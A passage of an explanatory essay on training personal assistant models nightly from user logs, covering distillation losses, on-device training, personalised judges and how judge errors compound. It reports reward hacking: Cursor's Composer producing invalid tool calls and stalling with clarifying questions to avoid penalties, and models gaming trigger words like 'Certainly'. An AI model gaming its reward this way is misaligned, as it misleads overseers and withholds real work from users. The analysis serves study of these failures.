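where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, and the sum runs over the tokens of the response. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of the log-ratio between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. If the student's hindsight probabilities for the lamp are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence is

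0.6 · log(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.7) ≈ 1.0

Each term counts in proportion to the student's own probability, so a setting that the student hardly ever chooses gets only a weak push.

In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues use an approximation that takes less compute because it scores only the tokens in the response. For the lamp, the only score is the log-ratio of −1.8 for "40". Averaged over many of the student's own attempts, the approximation gives the same update as the full loss. On any one evening, though, it works like a bad verdict with a finely graded strength, and most of the probability that "40" loses again goes to 55%.

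The 14,000 training conversations contained about 50,000 responses with a follow-up message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote these responses, rather than the model being trained, so the data was off-policy and the calculation is only approximate. Even so, the eight-billion-weight model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its creative-writing score rose from 13.7 to 16.2.

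The conversations came from a curated subset, about 3% of a larger collection, that favours complaints, corrections and requests for revision. With a random sample of the same size from the full collection, the gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell by 0.6. An ordinary household log would look more like the random sample, because most requests would have no informative follow-up.

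Kleine Buening and colleagues also fine-tuned the four-billion-weight model on the logged responses regardless of how users had reacted. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, and its score on following instructions fell from 81.9 to 73.2. Users had shown dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, and some of the responses came from a model weaker than the one being trained. The result is a reason not to train on everything in a log, but it doesn't show how well fine-tuning on only accepted attempts would have worked, because nobody had filtered the responses.

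To test adaptation to one person, the team simulated a user who likes concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 it won more than 95%. It did at least as well as a model that had the user's full profile in its prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted. But Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged which summaries that user would prefer, so part of the win rate may reflect what Qwen3-8B tends to rate as casual. A writing assistant might reach 50 interactions in a few days, but a lamp that gets one request an evening would take seven weeks.

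### OpenClaw-RL combines verdicts and hints

OpenClaw-RL, the live training system of Wang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning and distillation on the same attempts. Besides giving a verdict, the judge condenses any correction in the user's reply into a hint of one to three sentences. The judge model then scores the student's response again with the hint attached to the request, and its probabilities become the target for distillation. In the main experiments the judge and the student were the same kind of model, Qwen3-4B. The loss for each token is

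L = w₁ · L(verdict) + w₂ · L(hint)

with both weights set to 1. Any reaction that supports a clear verdict feeds the first term. The second term is zero when there is no hint, but a usable hint provides far more detail.

A vague hint may also disrupt training by changing the probabilities so much that a single attempt dominates the update. The judge therefore writes up to three hints for each attempt, and the system keeps the one whose most probable tokens overlap most with the student's. It also limits each log-ratio to between −1 and 1, so the lamp's −1.8 would count as −1.

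The student learned much faster when the hint term covered more alternatives. When it covered only the token the student had written, the student needed 31.0 sessions to learn its users' preferences. Covering the student's two most probable tokens cut this to 20.2 sessions, and covering four cut it to 10.3. Covering 20 saved only another half session. This fits the lamp example, in which pushing against 40% alone moves the probability to the wrong setting.

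A larger model, Qwen3-32B, simulated all the users in these tests, and their preferences concerned style. A pupil wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. A grader wanted comments of at least 100 tokens. A schoolteacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!" Each session was one task based on a school mathematics problem, and the opening message never mentioned the preference. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the student model's first reply met the preference in three sessions in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five runs. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that don't change the model's weights.

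| Method | Sessions, one model per user | Sessions, one model shared by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and hints | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Verdicts only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Mem0 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee | 15.1 | 14.9 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing a model helped because the three users' preferences are related. A simpler possible explanation is that the shared model had about thirty sessions to learn from by the time each user had held ten. Sharing would work less well if users wanted opposite things from the same request, as two households with different ideas of cosiness would.

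A larger judge barely helped. The student needed an average of 12.3 sessions with an eight-billion-parameter judge, against 12.5 with the usual four-billion-parameter one. The comparison is shaky, because the 12.5 and the three figures behind it are identical to the results reported elsewhere for a 32-billion-parameter student, and the small student with its usual judge needed 10.3. Even the larger judge was small for a nightly teacher, and noticing bold text or a missing "well done!" takes little skill. The experiment doesn't show whether a much stronger teacher would help with preferences that are harder to recognise.

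### Memory compared with weight updates

With one model per user, the combined training and the two memory systems each needed about 15 sessions on average, but the results varied by user. For the pupil, Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions and weight training needed 19.2. For the grader, weight training needed 11.8 and the better memory system needed 14.8. Weight training also needed slightly fewer sessions for the schoolteacher, 14.0 against 15.0.

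A single sentence in a memory file could have expressed any of these preferences, so the test could reveal little of weight training's supposed advantage in learning preferences that are hard to put into words. Wang and colleagues point out that memory lengthens every prompt, which matters more as notes accumulate. *Sleep-Time Training* found a larger advantage for weight training, but its scoring favoured the trained student.

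LaMP, a benchmark built on recorded histories, gives better evidence about combining retrieval with adapters. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) used it to compare adapters with retrieval, which puts a user's most similar past records into the prompt. On the task of predicting which tag a user would give a film, retrieval alone reached an accuracy of 0.278, an adapter alone 0.468, and the two together 0.547. The combination was best on all seven tasks. However, that adapter had learned the task from many other users' records, so these results are weak evidence about personal adapters.

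The team then trained a second, personal adapter for each user on top of the first, and compared results with and without it, keeping one retrieved record in the prompt in both cases. The personal adapter raised the film tagging score from 0.361 to 0.488. Training on a different user's history gained only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement came from the user's own records. The personal adapter made little difference on other tasks. The news categorisation score went from 0.805 to 0.811, and results on two writing tasks got slightly worse.

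Even for film tagging, heavy users produced most of the gain, which was 3.0 points when averaged over users and 12.7 when averaged over all queries. When Geyko and colleagues repeated the experiment on a phone, users with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points on average, and the eight users with 100 or more gained 17. A memory can use a preference after a single record, so it's the better choice early on, and an adapter becomes worth training as the log grows. These adapters learned from choices that people had recorded themselves, whereas a teacher's labels would contain additional mistakes.

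### Training on the user's own device

OpenClaw-RL used eight GPUs, six to train and serve the student and two to run the judge. To keep the log at home, a user would need to fit all of this onto one machine.

In *LOCAL*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory to run a model with seven billion weights that answers requests, judges past attempts and trains adapters. The weights take up about 13.5 GB, and everything else shares the rest. Memory use peaked between 21.6 and 23.5 GB across the settings they tested.

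The main drawback is that requests wait longer for the card. With no background work, 95% of requests waited less than 0.002 seconds. Judging raised this figure to 1.4 seconds. Training raised it to 4.1 seconds, because a request had to wait for the current training task to finish. When the team made training stop at the next safe point, the figure fell to 2.7 seconds, but the card completed 272 training steps an hour instead of 347. Each new version of the adapter also invalidates stored calculations from earlier conversations. LOCAL redoes the most useful ones in idle moments before switching to the new version.

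A nightly loop avoids most of this competition. The simplest arrangement is to stop answering, train, and start again, which took about 12 seconds each time in the LOCAL tests. That pause would be annoying during a conversation but is harmless overnight, and this arrangement also used less peak memory. The tests measured only speed and memory, so it's unknown whether the model improved at its job. They also ran without a large teacher on the card, since the seven-billion-weight model did the judging.

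Geyko and colleagues trained a three-billion-weight model on an iPhone 17 Pro. They stored the fixed weights at four bits each and trained a rank-8 adapter with three passes over each user's history. Training still used 4.1 GB of memory for examples of 1,024 tokens, and the phone's operating system shuts down any app that uses much more than about 6 GB. They could train an eight-billion-weight model only on examples shorter than nearly all of the users' real records.

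Time and energy grew in line with the amount of text:

time ≈ 0.0112 seconds × training tokens + 13 seconds

energy ≈ 0.04 joules × training tokens

A history of 405 records took 1.74 hours on battery power and used 47% of a charge. A history of 987 records drained a full battery a little over halfway through, and it took more than seven hours with the phone plugged in. Within about half an hour of starting, the phone heated up and slowed to roughly half its initial speed. Pausing to let it cool didn't help, because the pauses took more time than the faster steps saved.

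The small adapter saves much less time than memory because each step still runs the text through the whole fixed model and carries the error signal back through it. These two passes took at least 93% of the computing time. Part of the delay came from Apple's MLX library, whose fast code for the backward calculation had errors and was never used. After Geyko and colleagues repaired the code, training ran 1.47 times faster and used a third less energy.

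Training on one night's new lessons would take much less time and battery than training on a full history. Kongsilp's simulated user made 30 requests a day. At 530 tokens each, the median for one user in the phone study, three passes over 30 lessons come to 47,700 tokens. By the formulas above, training on them would take about nine minutes and 3.4% of a charge. Replay would add to this, since each older lesson in the mix takes as much time and charge as a new one. On the iPhone, training also had to run in the open app with the screen on, so the user would have to leave the phone that way at bedtime, preferably on its charger. The nine minutes don't include judging the small model's attempts. Either the small model would have to judge them itself on the phone, or the log would have to be sent to a larger teacher elsewhere.

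## Whether a general model can judge by one person's standard

Wherever the judging happens, the labels are only worth training on if they match what this user counts as good. With a lamp, the user's adjustments to the dimmer mostly show what that is. It is harder to tell with an alarm clock. Suppose a user says "wake me at six" every evening and the student sets the alarm for six, but every morning the user snoozes it three times and gets up at half past. The teacher could label last night's alarm setting in at least three ways, depending on what "good" means.

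| What "good" means | Verdict | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good by a general rubric | Good, because the user asked for six and got six | None |
| What this user would approve of now | Bad, because the user keeps snoozing | Set the alarm for 6:30 |
| What this user would endorse on reflection | Bad, because the user is still in bed after six | Ring at six, with an alarm that stops only when the user gets up |

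A general rubric labels a request for a six o'clock alarm the same way for every user. But even one user's judgment can change, since someone who approves of the alarm at ten in the evening may disapprove of it when it rings. The log records the snoozes as the user's reaction, so a teacher that learns from reactions will learn the morning preference instead of the evening one.

Reflection means what the user would say after considering both moments. The table assumes that they would still want to be up at six, but the log would look the same if they decided that six was never realistic, or that they enjoy the half hour of dozing and want nothing changed.

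Tutoring raises the same problem. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built a test in which simulated students choose between answers in different teaching styles. They warn that the style a student likes may not be the one that teaches them most, and recommend that a real tutor also measure learning. A household log records snoozing but has no separate measure, like exam results, to compare it with.

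### Three premises

The case for using a general model as the teacher goes roughly like this:

1. The log reveals what this user prefers.
2. The teacher can infer that preference from the log.
3. The teacher then judges by that preference instead of its own taste.

If all three hold, the student learns this user's standard from the labels. The relevant studies mostly measure what people chose at the time, or what others thought they would choose. None measured whether people later stood by their choices, so they provide very little evidence about reflection.

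### What the log reveals

A person's past choices help a general model predict their other choices somewhat. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used choices between chatbot answers that 854 real people had made on Chatbot Arena and PRISM. On PRISM, a judge with 70 billion parameters predicted 57.8% of a person's choices when it saw some of their earlier ones, and 53.9% when it saw demographic details instead. Guessing would get 50%. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional earlier choice the judge saw, over a range of 2 to 15 choices.

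But a choice doesn't show why the person made it, a problem Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. Someone who picks one answer over another may like its content or only its layout. Similarly, a user may snooze an alarm because it was too early or too quiet, or because they went to bed late. More mornings of the same kind don't help much, because the log never includes one when the alarm rang at half past six.

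What the system knows about a user may also be irrelevant to the decision. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) call this persona sparsity in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor gives little help in guessing which drinks they like. Similarly, a year of lamp settings would give little help in choosing an alarm time.

### Whether the teacher can infer the preference

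Dong and colleagues gave four language models a description of a real person and two answers to a question, and asked which answer fitted that person. GPT-4 did best, choosing correctly 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets. Its highest score, 94.6%, was on Reddit posts where one option plainly reflected a trait in the description, a task closer to reading comprehension than to judging taste. Its average on the other three datasets was 65%.

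GPT-4's age may not matter much here. It answered 62.3% of 300 survey questions correctly, and a majority vote of people who read the same descriptions got 63.3%. The descriptions probably didn't contain the answer, in which case a better model wouldn't have found it either.

Newer models seem to reach a similar limit. Puech and colleagues used a 2026 model, gpt-6-luna, to play the students in their test. Two of the researchers then labelled 204 of the same comparisons, each guessing what the described student would prefer. The model agreed with them 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69.6% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Two larger models did no better than 74.5%. All of these figures compare outsiders' guesses about a fictional student, and one of the two researchers had written the student profiles.

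SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, tries to make better use of a real person's history. A model looks at pairs of answers and guesses, with reasons, which one the user chose. The method discards the reasons behind wrong guesses and writes a short description of the user from the rest. It then adds the user's past choices that best help to predict other choices it has held back. Llama judges were right 52% to 57% of the time without this help, and at best 62% with it.

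These scores are low partly because the team kept only pairs on which five model judges strongly disagreed. Dong and colleagues also used PRISM, but without that filter, and an earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 72%, compared with 54% for the unaided Llama in this study. The filter probably lowers scores because many of the choices a general model gets right are ones most people would agree on.

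A stronger model helped on only one of the platforms. With no personal information, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% on Chatbot Arena and 56.5% on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena data was public and may have been part of the model's training. Adding the SynthesizeMe material lowered the Chatbot Arena score to 66.4% and raised the PRISM score to 57.8%.

PRISM users had also written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model, which is the closest these studies come to a considered preference. Ryan and colleagues had another model compare these statements with SynthesizeMe's descriptions of the users. With the largest Llama, 56.1% of the descriptions strongly matched their own user, but 46% to 47% also strongly matched a random one. Much of the typical description would have fitted almost anyone. The gap may also be small because people's choices don't follow their stated wishes.

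Model judges may agree with people much less often when the requests are personalized. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own kind of task instead of trusting benchmark scores. Six graduate students compared answers to coding questions on behalf of a described user, either a beginner or an advanced developer, and model judges did the same. People and models agreed 89.5% of the time on ordinary benchmark prompts, but only 50.0% of the time on prompts that a model had rewritten to suit the described user, which is no better than chance (kappa −0.06).

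However, the students also agreed with each other only 40.0% of the time on the rewritten prompts, down from 94.4%. There were only eight such prompts, the answers were long, and some students admitted to skimming them. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right. The three model judges agreed every time on those eight items, partly because the team had selected for agreement among judges. A panel of models can be unanimous where people disagree, so its unanimity wouldn't show that its judgments match the user's.

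A teacher could abstain when it is unsure. When GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right about 90% of the time on PRISM and 80% on the survey questions. But it was that certain on only 12% of the PRISM items and 16% of the survey questions. At those rates, a user who makes 30 requests a day would give the teacher about four lessons a night. Abstaining also doesn't work for every model, since GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the survey when it said it was certain.

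### Whether the teacher applies the preference

Describing a user to a model judge can change its verdicts. Itzhak and colleagues had model judges compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on the same benchmark prompts. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons when the instructions described a beginner and 91% when they described an advanced developer. But the descriptions stated what each user liked, so the judges had little to infer.

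The effect is harder to find with real people. In one test, Dong and colleagues cut each PRISM description down to its least important item. GPT-4 was right 72.7% of the time with either the full description or the single item. The full description did help on the survey questions, where accuracy was 63.4% with it and 58.8% with the single item.

Ryan and colleagues also trained Llama models on the pooled choices of many users, with no information about the individual. These models were right 68% to 71% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM, better than every Llama judge that used personal history. Adding personal descriptions did not reliably change their accuracy. A teacher could therefore agree with a user most of the time without having learned anything specific to that user.

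The opposite mistake is to apply a known preference where it doesn't belong. Feng, Gan and colleagues used a language model to generate test cases in which an assistant must decide whether a stored preference bears on a new request (*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, 2026). In one, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for music to fall asleep to. When the right decision was to ignore the preference, people ignored it 86% of the time, while four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time.

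Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at judging by one person's standard. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.1 (12% versus 28%), but the smallest model scored lowest.

Their remedy is to have the model consider why the user would have phrased the request that way:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) · P(intent | memory)

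Suppose the log suggests that "six" really means half past on four mornings out of five. One evening the user says, "Wake me at six, I've got a flight." If the user would mention a flight in half of the requests that mean exactly six, and in 2% of the others, the probability that this one means six is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86

A teacher that applied only the usual habit would put it at 0.2, and the user might miss the flight. The method improved the models' accuracy in identifying what users wanted by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of the known failures from a large commercial assistant.

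### Borrowing from similar users

One person supplies few informative choices. In the data that Ryan and colleagues used, the median user had made 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM. So few choices make it hard even to check whether a teacher suits a user. If a teacher predicts 7 out of 10 choices correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%. Narrowing that interval to ten percentage points either way takes about 80 choices. A home assistant might log 80 requests in three days, but many of them would be repeats that add little information.

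The usual remedy is to borrow from other people. Puech and colleagues tested it on groups of 350 simulated students who arrived one after another. Each student asked 24 questions, and for every question chose between two answers in different teaching styles. There were six styles in all, and the program had to learn which ones to offer. Their program, CODuel, gives each new student a starting estimate that combines two parts:

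starting estimate = λ · (a broad guess that assumes little) + (1 − λ) · (patterns from earlier students)

CODuel then revises the estimate after every choice. On a scale where offering random styles scores 0 and always offering the student's two favourites scores 100, it scored 44 to 48. The same kind of learner without data from other students scored 27 to 30.

The formula also shows how slowly the program adapts to unusual users. CODuel keeps λ at or above 20/(20 + n), where n is the number of earlier students. After 300 students the minimum is about 6%, so the program may start out giving 94% of the weight to patterns borrowed from earlier students. If each of the new student's choices is twice as probable under the broad guess as under the borrowed patterns, the broad guess outweighs them after four choices. That is a modest delay in a tutoring session with 24 questions, but an alarm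 that rings once a day would rely mainly on other people's patterns for four days.

CODuel's benefits varied across eight hand-written student profiles, with scores ranging from 29 for a student retaking the course to 61 for a humanities graduate. Two other methods, which start each new student near the average, scored 23 on these profiles, and learning from each student alone scored 30.

In a separate simulation where users had nothing in common, the other methods that shared data did 48% to 207% worse than learning from each user alone. CODuel avoided this by sharing data only if that had improved predictions for earlier users. But it checks this for users as a group, so the check wouldn't protect one unusual person among many typical ones. If most people who snooze want a later alarm, the teacher would apply that explanation to a user who snoozes but wants help getting up.

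### Emulating one user and asking questions

Gwern Branwen's essay *Guardian Angels* (2025, revised 2026) argues for a more radical approach, which is to replace the general judge with a model trained to resemble one user as closely as possible. Branwen objects that ordinary chatbot training averages the preferences of people who disagree and treats their disagreement as noise. A model trained on one person's emails, chats and notes would learn to predict what that person would say, and could evaluate work by their values. When unsure, it would ask the user and train on the answer so that it wouldn't need to ask again.

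The argument for asking the user questions is that ordinary records reveal so little. Branwen points out that daily life is highly predictable, so after a while another day of records adds almost nothing. But people's differences in personality and values may come down to a fairly small amount of information, which good questions could uncover quickly. Suppose the user's ideal time to get up is one of the eight quarter-hours from 6:00 to 7:45. Records of an alarm set for six might never reveal which one, however many mornings they cover. Three yes-or-no questions can find it if the answers are reliable, starting with "Would you rather get up before seven?"

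Branwen suggests finding good questions by training several versions of the model and asking about cases where their predictions are uncertain. In another technique, a model drafts several possible answers to each candidate question before choosing which question to ask the user. The number of questions should fall over time to a few hard ones a day.

The proposal is mostly untested. Branwen rates confidence in it as only "possible" and was exploring a first prototype, based on Branwen's own writing, in summer 2026. Success would be hard to demonstrate to anyone else, because Branwen regards the user as the only person who can judge the result. The design is also very different from a small student model on a home computer. Branwen expects a good system to cost more than $1,000 a month and considers local models a dangerous temptation.

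Some evidence suggests that a short description of a user, even an accurate one, would not be enough for a teacher model to judge what suits that user on a particular request. In Puech and colleagues' data, stable differences between the new simulated students explained 30% to 50% of the variation in which styles suited them. Another 41% to 57% depended on the particular question, although some of that was inconsistency in the model playing the students.

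The alarm example raises a more basic difficulty. When people disagree about what is good, Branwen's solution is to ask the user, but this user would give one answer at ten in the evening and another at six in the morning. A faithful copy would reproduce both answers, along with the snoozing. Branwen wants the system to help people develop their ideals instead of settling for their average preferences, but records of what someone did are mostly records of their habits. To learn which habits the user would like to lose, the teacher would have to ask about that too.

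## How errors reinforce themselves

In a nightly loop, one wrong label can spoil many lessons. A student trained on the mistake makes it more often, and the teacher then evaluates the new cases by the same faulty standard.

Suppose a user says "lock up" every night, and the front door has a quiet lock and the back door a loud one. When the student locks both, the user sometimes complains about the noise. When it locks only the front door, nobody notices, so the log records a request followed by silence. A teacher that takes silence as approval will accept the wrong action slightly more often than the right one.

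### A small advantage compounds

Let p be the share of these attempts that leave the back door unlocked. The teacher accepts them at rate b and all other attempts at rate a, so the lessons contain errors and other attempts in the ratio pb to (1 − p)a. The simplest assumption about training is that the next student reproduces the accepted attempts in exactly these proportions. Each round then multiplies the odds of the error by b/a:

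p′ / (1 − p′) = (b/a) · p / (1 − p)

With b = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. An error that starts at 5% of attempts reaches 12% after five rounds, about 25% after ten and 67% after twenty. A spot check of the teacher's verdicts could easily miss the cause, since the two acceptance rates differ by only ten percentage points.

Real training usually moves the student only part of the way towards its lessons. If each round covered a tenth of the distance, the error would take about 94 nightly rounds to reach 25%, or three months instead of ten days. The error would still grow, but there would be more time to notice it.

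The rate a also changes over time, because it averages over successes and all failures other than the error in question, and the mix of these shifts. For example, a weak student might succeed 13% of the time, make one particular error 5% of the time and fail in other ways the remaining 82%. If the judge accepts 60% of the successes, 50% of the particular errors and 10% of the other failures, a starts at only 0.17. The error's share rises to 14% after one round and 19% after two. By then most attempts are successes, which the judge accepts more often than the error, so the error slowly declines. In this model, whatever the judge accepts most often eventually takes over, so an error that looks slightly worse than a success is temporary, but one that looks slightly better, like the quiet back door, is permanent.

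### Random mistakes and blind spots

A judge can make many mistakes without causing this kind of growth if the mistakes are random. Suppose it gets 30% of its verdicts wrong, regardless of what the attempt looks like. It then accepts 70% of successes and 30% of failures, so each round multiplies the odds of failure by 0.3/0.7. A student that starts out failing 87% of the time would fail less than 9% of the time after five rounds, or after one round with a perfect judge.

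Reinforcement learning has a similar rule. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of automatic judges that make mistakes, mostly in mathematics and programming. For random mistakes, the speed of learning depends on the gap

J = (share of successes accepted) − (share of failures accepted)

The student learns more slowly as J shrinks, stops learning when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. In one study, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still improved its score on a mathematics test from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips.

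The rule has exceptions. An eight-billion-weight Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. On programming tasks, false accepts did more damage than false rejections at the same J. The result of fine-tuning on accepted attempts depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, not their difference. A judge that accepts 10% of successes and 1% of failures has a J of only 0.09, but the few attempts it accepts make fairly clean training data.

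Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent mistakes by a judge in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models by reinforcement learning on sums with several decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer, and built specific faults into the judge. Random mistakes only delayed learning, as did consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format. Even when the judge rejected every answer in English, one of the models still learned, by answering in Chinese.

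Consistent false accepts were much more harmful. When the judge accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word. Its arithmetic stayed mostly correct, but it stopped improving too early. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct judge.

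Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain trigger t

The advantage is calculated as in GRPO, by comparing an answer with others to the same question, but using rewards from a correct judge. C is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest and negative if they tend to be worse. When C was negative, common triggers caused collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear because the correct part of the reward penalized them. Triggers with a positive C usually spread, and the model's performance plateaued.

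In a home, a teacher that approves every attempt ending in "Done!" would mostly waste lessons. Approving every attempt in which no device reports a fault could do more damage, because the easiest way to avoid a fault is to leave the devices alone, and the small model could learn to do that.

The judge's error rate before training did not reliably predict the outcome. In another test, the judge accepted answers that were close to correct, and training reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors, so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. The judge now made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because its mistakes pushed them in one direction. A teacher that accepts lamp settings that are too dim, but not too bright, could similarly push a student towards dimmer settings.

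### Why weak students are most at risk

How many of the lessons are wrong depends on the student as well as the judge. If the student succeeds at rate s, and the judge accepts successes at rate t and failures at rate f, then

share of wrong lessons = (1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + st]

The table applies this to two judges and two students.

| Judge | Wrong lessons if the student succeeds 13% of the time | Wrong lessons if the student succeeds 60% of the time |
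|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60% of successes and 16% of failures | 64% | 15% |
| Accepts 60% of successes and 1% of failures | 10% | 1% |

A weak student fails so often that even if a judge wrongly accepts only a small fraction of the failures, they can outnumber the accepted successes. Screening tests for rare diseases produce mostly false alarms for the same reason. With the less careful judge, most lessons are wrong when the student succeeds less than 21% of the time.

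These acceptance rates are roughly realistic for a small judge. Kongsilp tested two versions of such a judge on recorded reactions from simulated users. The older version counted 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, and the newer one counted 1.0%. For plain acceptances, the figures were 70% and 59%. The match with the table is loose because these are shares of particular reactions, not of all attempts. Also, the students' starting score of 13 out of 100 was an average reward, which gives credit for partly correct purchases, rather than a success rate.

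By the odds model, even the weak student with the less careful judge should improve, because 36% of its lessons are right, compared with 13% of its attempts. But the model assumes many attempts per round, and one user supplies few. With 30 attempts in a day, this student would get on average 2.3 correct lessons and 4.2 wrong ones. On about one night in eleven, it would get no correct lessons and train entirely on failures. A student that succeeds 60% of the time would get about 11 correct lessons and two wrong ones, so a night without a correct lesson is far less likely.

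The wrong lessons may also have more in common with each other than the correct ones do. Succeeding at "lock up" takes different commands from succeeding at "make it cosy", but a student can fail at both by doing nothing and apologising. A few such lessons could teach it a general habit of giving up. In Kongsilp's shorter simulations, which lasted two weeks to two months, some students trained on failed attempts on the first night and never recovered.

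The table understates the risk for stronger students because it assumes that the judge catches the same share of failures from every student. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without access to the right answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. If the judge in the table also accepted 83% of failures, 48% of the lessons would be wrong even for the student that succeeds 60% of the time. The cited comparison used separate models, so it doesn't show how the rejection rate changes as one student trains.

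### Attempts that never get a label

An attempt with no label doesn't become a lesson, but it can still affect training if other attempts are penalized, because no label is then better than a bad one.

The AI code editor Cursor has used this effect on purpose. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

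0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does better by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. Cursor rolled out each new version and collected data on it within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

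The same arithmetic later caused trouble in Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system that turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It tests each new version for serious loss of ability before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Nearly all the training data therefore comes from the version being trained. The rewards come from many users, who all share one model.

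In a live comparison, training improved Composer 1.5 modestly. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two measures probably overlap with what the training rewarded, so they are stronger evidence that the training reached its target than that the code got better.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. When Composer was likely to fail a task, an invalid call therefore avoided the penalty for failing, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on such tasks. This behaviour doesn't require a plan, since training favours whatever raises the average reward, though Jackson and colleagues describe it as deliberate. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

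The other case was harder to recognise because the behaviour was often good. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it never wrote. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and write the code. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

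Jackson and colleagues are not very worried about such cases. They argue that cheating in a simulated environment just raises the score, but real users with work to do will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps improve the training. This is convincing for hacks that annoy people or change a number someone is watching, but less so for bugs that users can't see. A household also has neither millions of users nor an engineering team. Suppose the share of requests on which a home assistant acts without asking a question falls from 50% to 40%. Detecting that change reliably takes nearly 400 requests from before it and as many from after it, or about two weeks of logs on each side at 30 requests a day.

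The same weakness can appear in a nightly loop with a cautious teacher. If the teacher abstains whenever the evidence is unclear, and bad verdicts carry a penalty, training can favour attempts with unclear results. The student could then learn to ask "Which lamp do you mean?" even when only one lamp is on, because asking is less likely to be penalised than dimming a lamp.

A loop that fine-tunes only on accepted attempts doesn't create this incentive, because the student has no penalties to avoid. Instead, missing labels mean that some requests never produce lessons. The student keeps its old errors on those requests, and lessons about other requests can change how it handles them without anyone checking the result. For example, Shopify's missing refusals led its assistant to search for customers who were doctors.

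### Optimising against an imperfect judge

The broken tool calls are an example of a general problem. A judge that agrees with the user on ordinary attempts may disagree on unusual ones, and training can move the student towards the attempts that the judge overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect, made with models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings were too expensive, so a model with six billion weights labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The researchers trained smaller judge models on these labels, then optimised a language model against a small judge and scored the results with the six-billion-weight model. The small judge's scores kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell.

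They tested two forms of optimisation. The simpler one generates n answers and keeps the one that the small judge likes best. Its true reward follows

R = d(α − βd)

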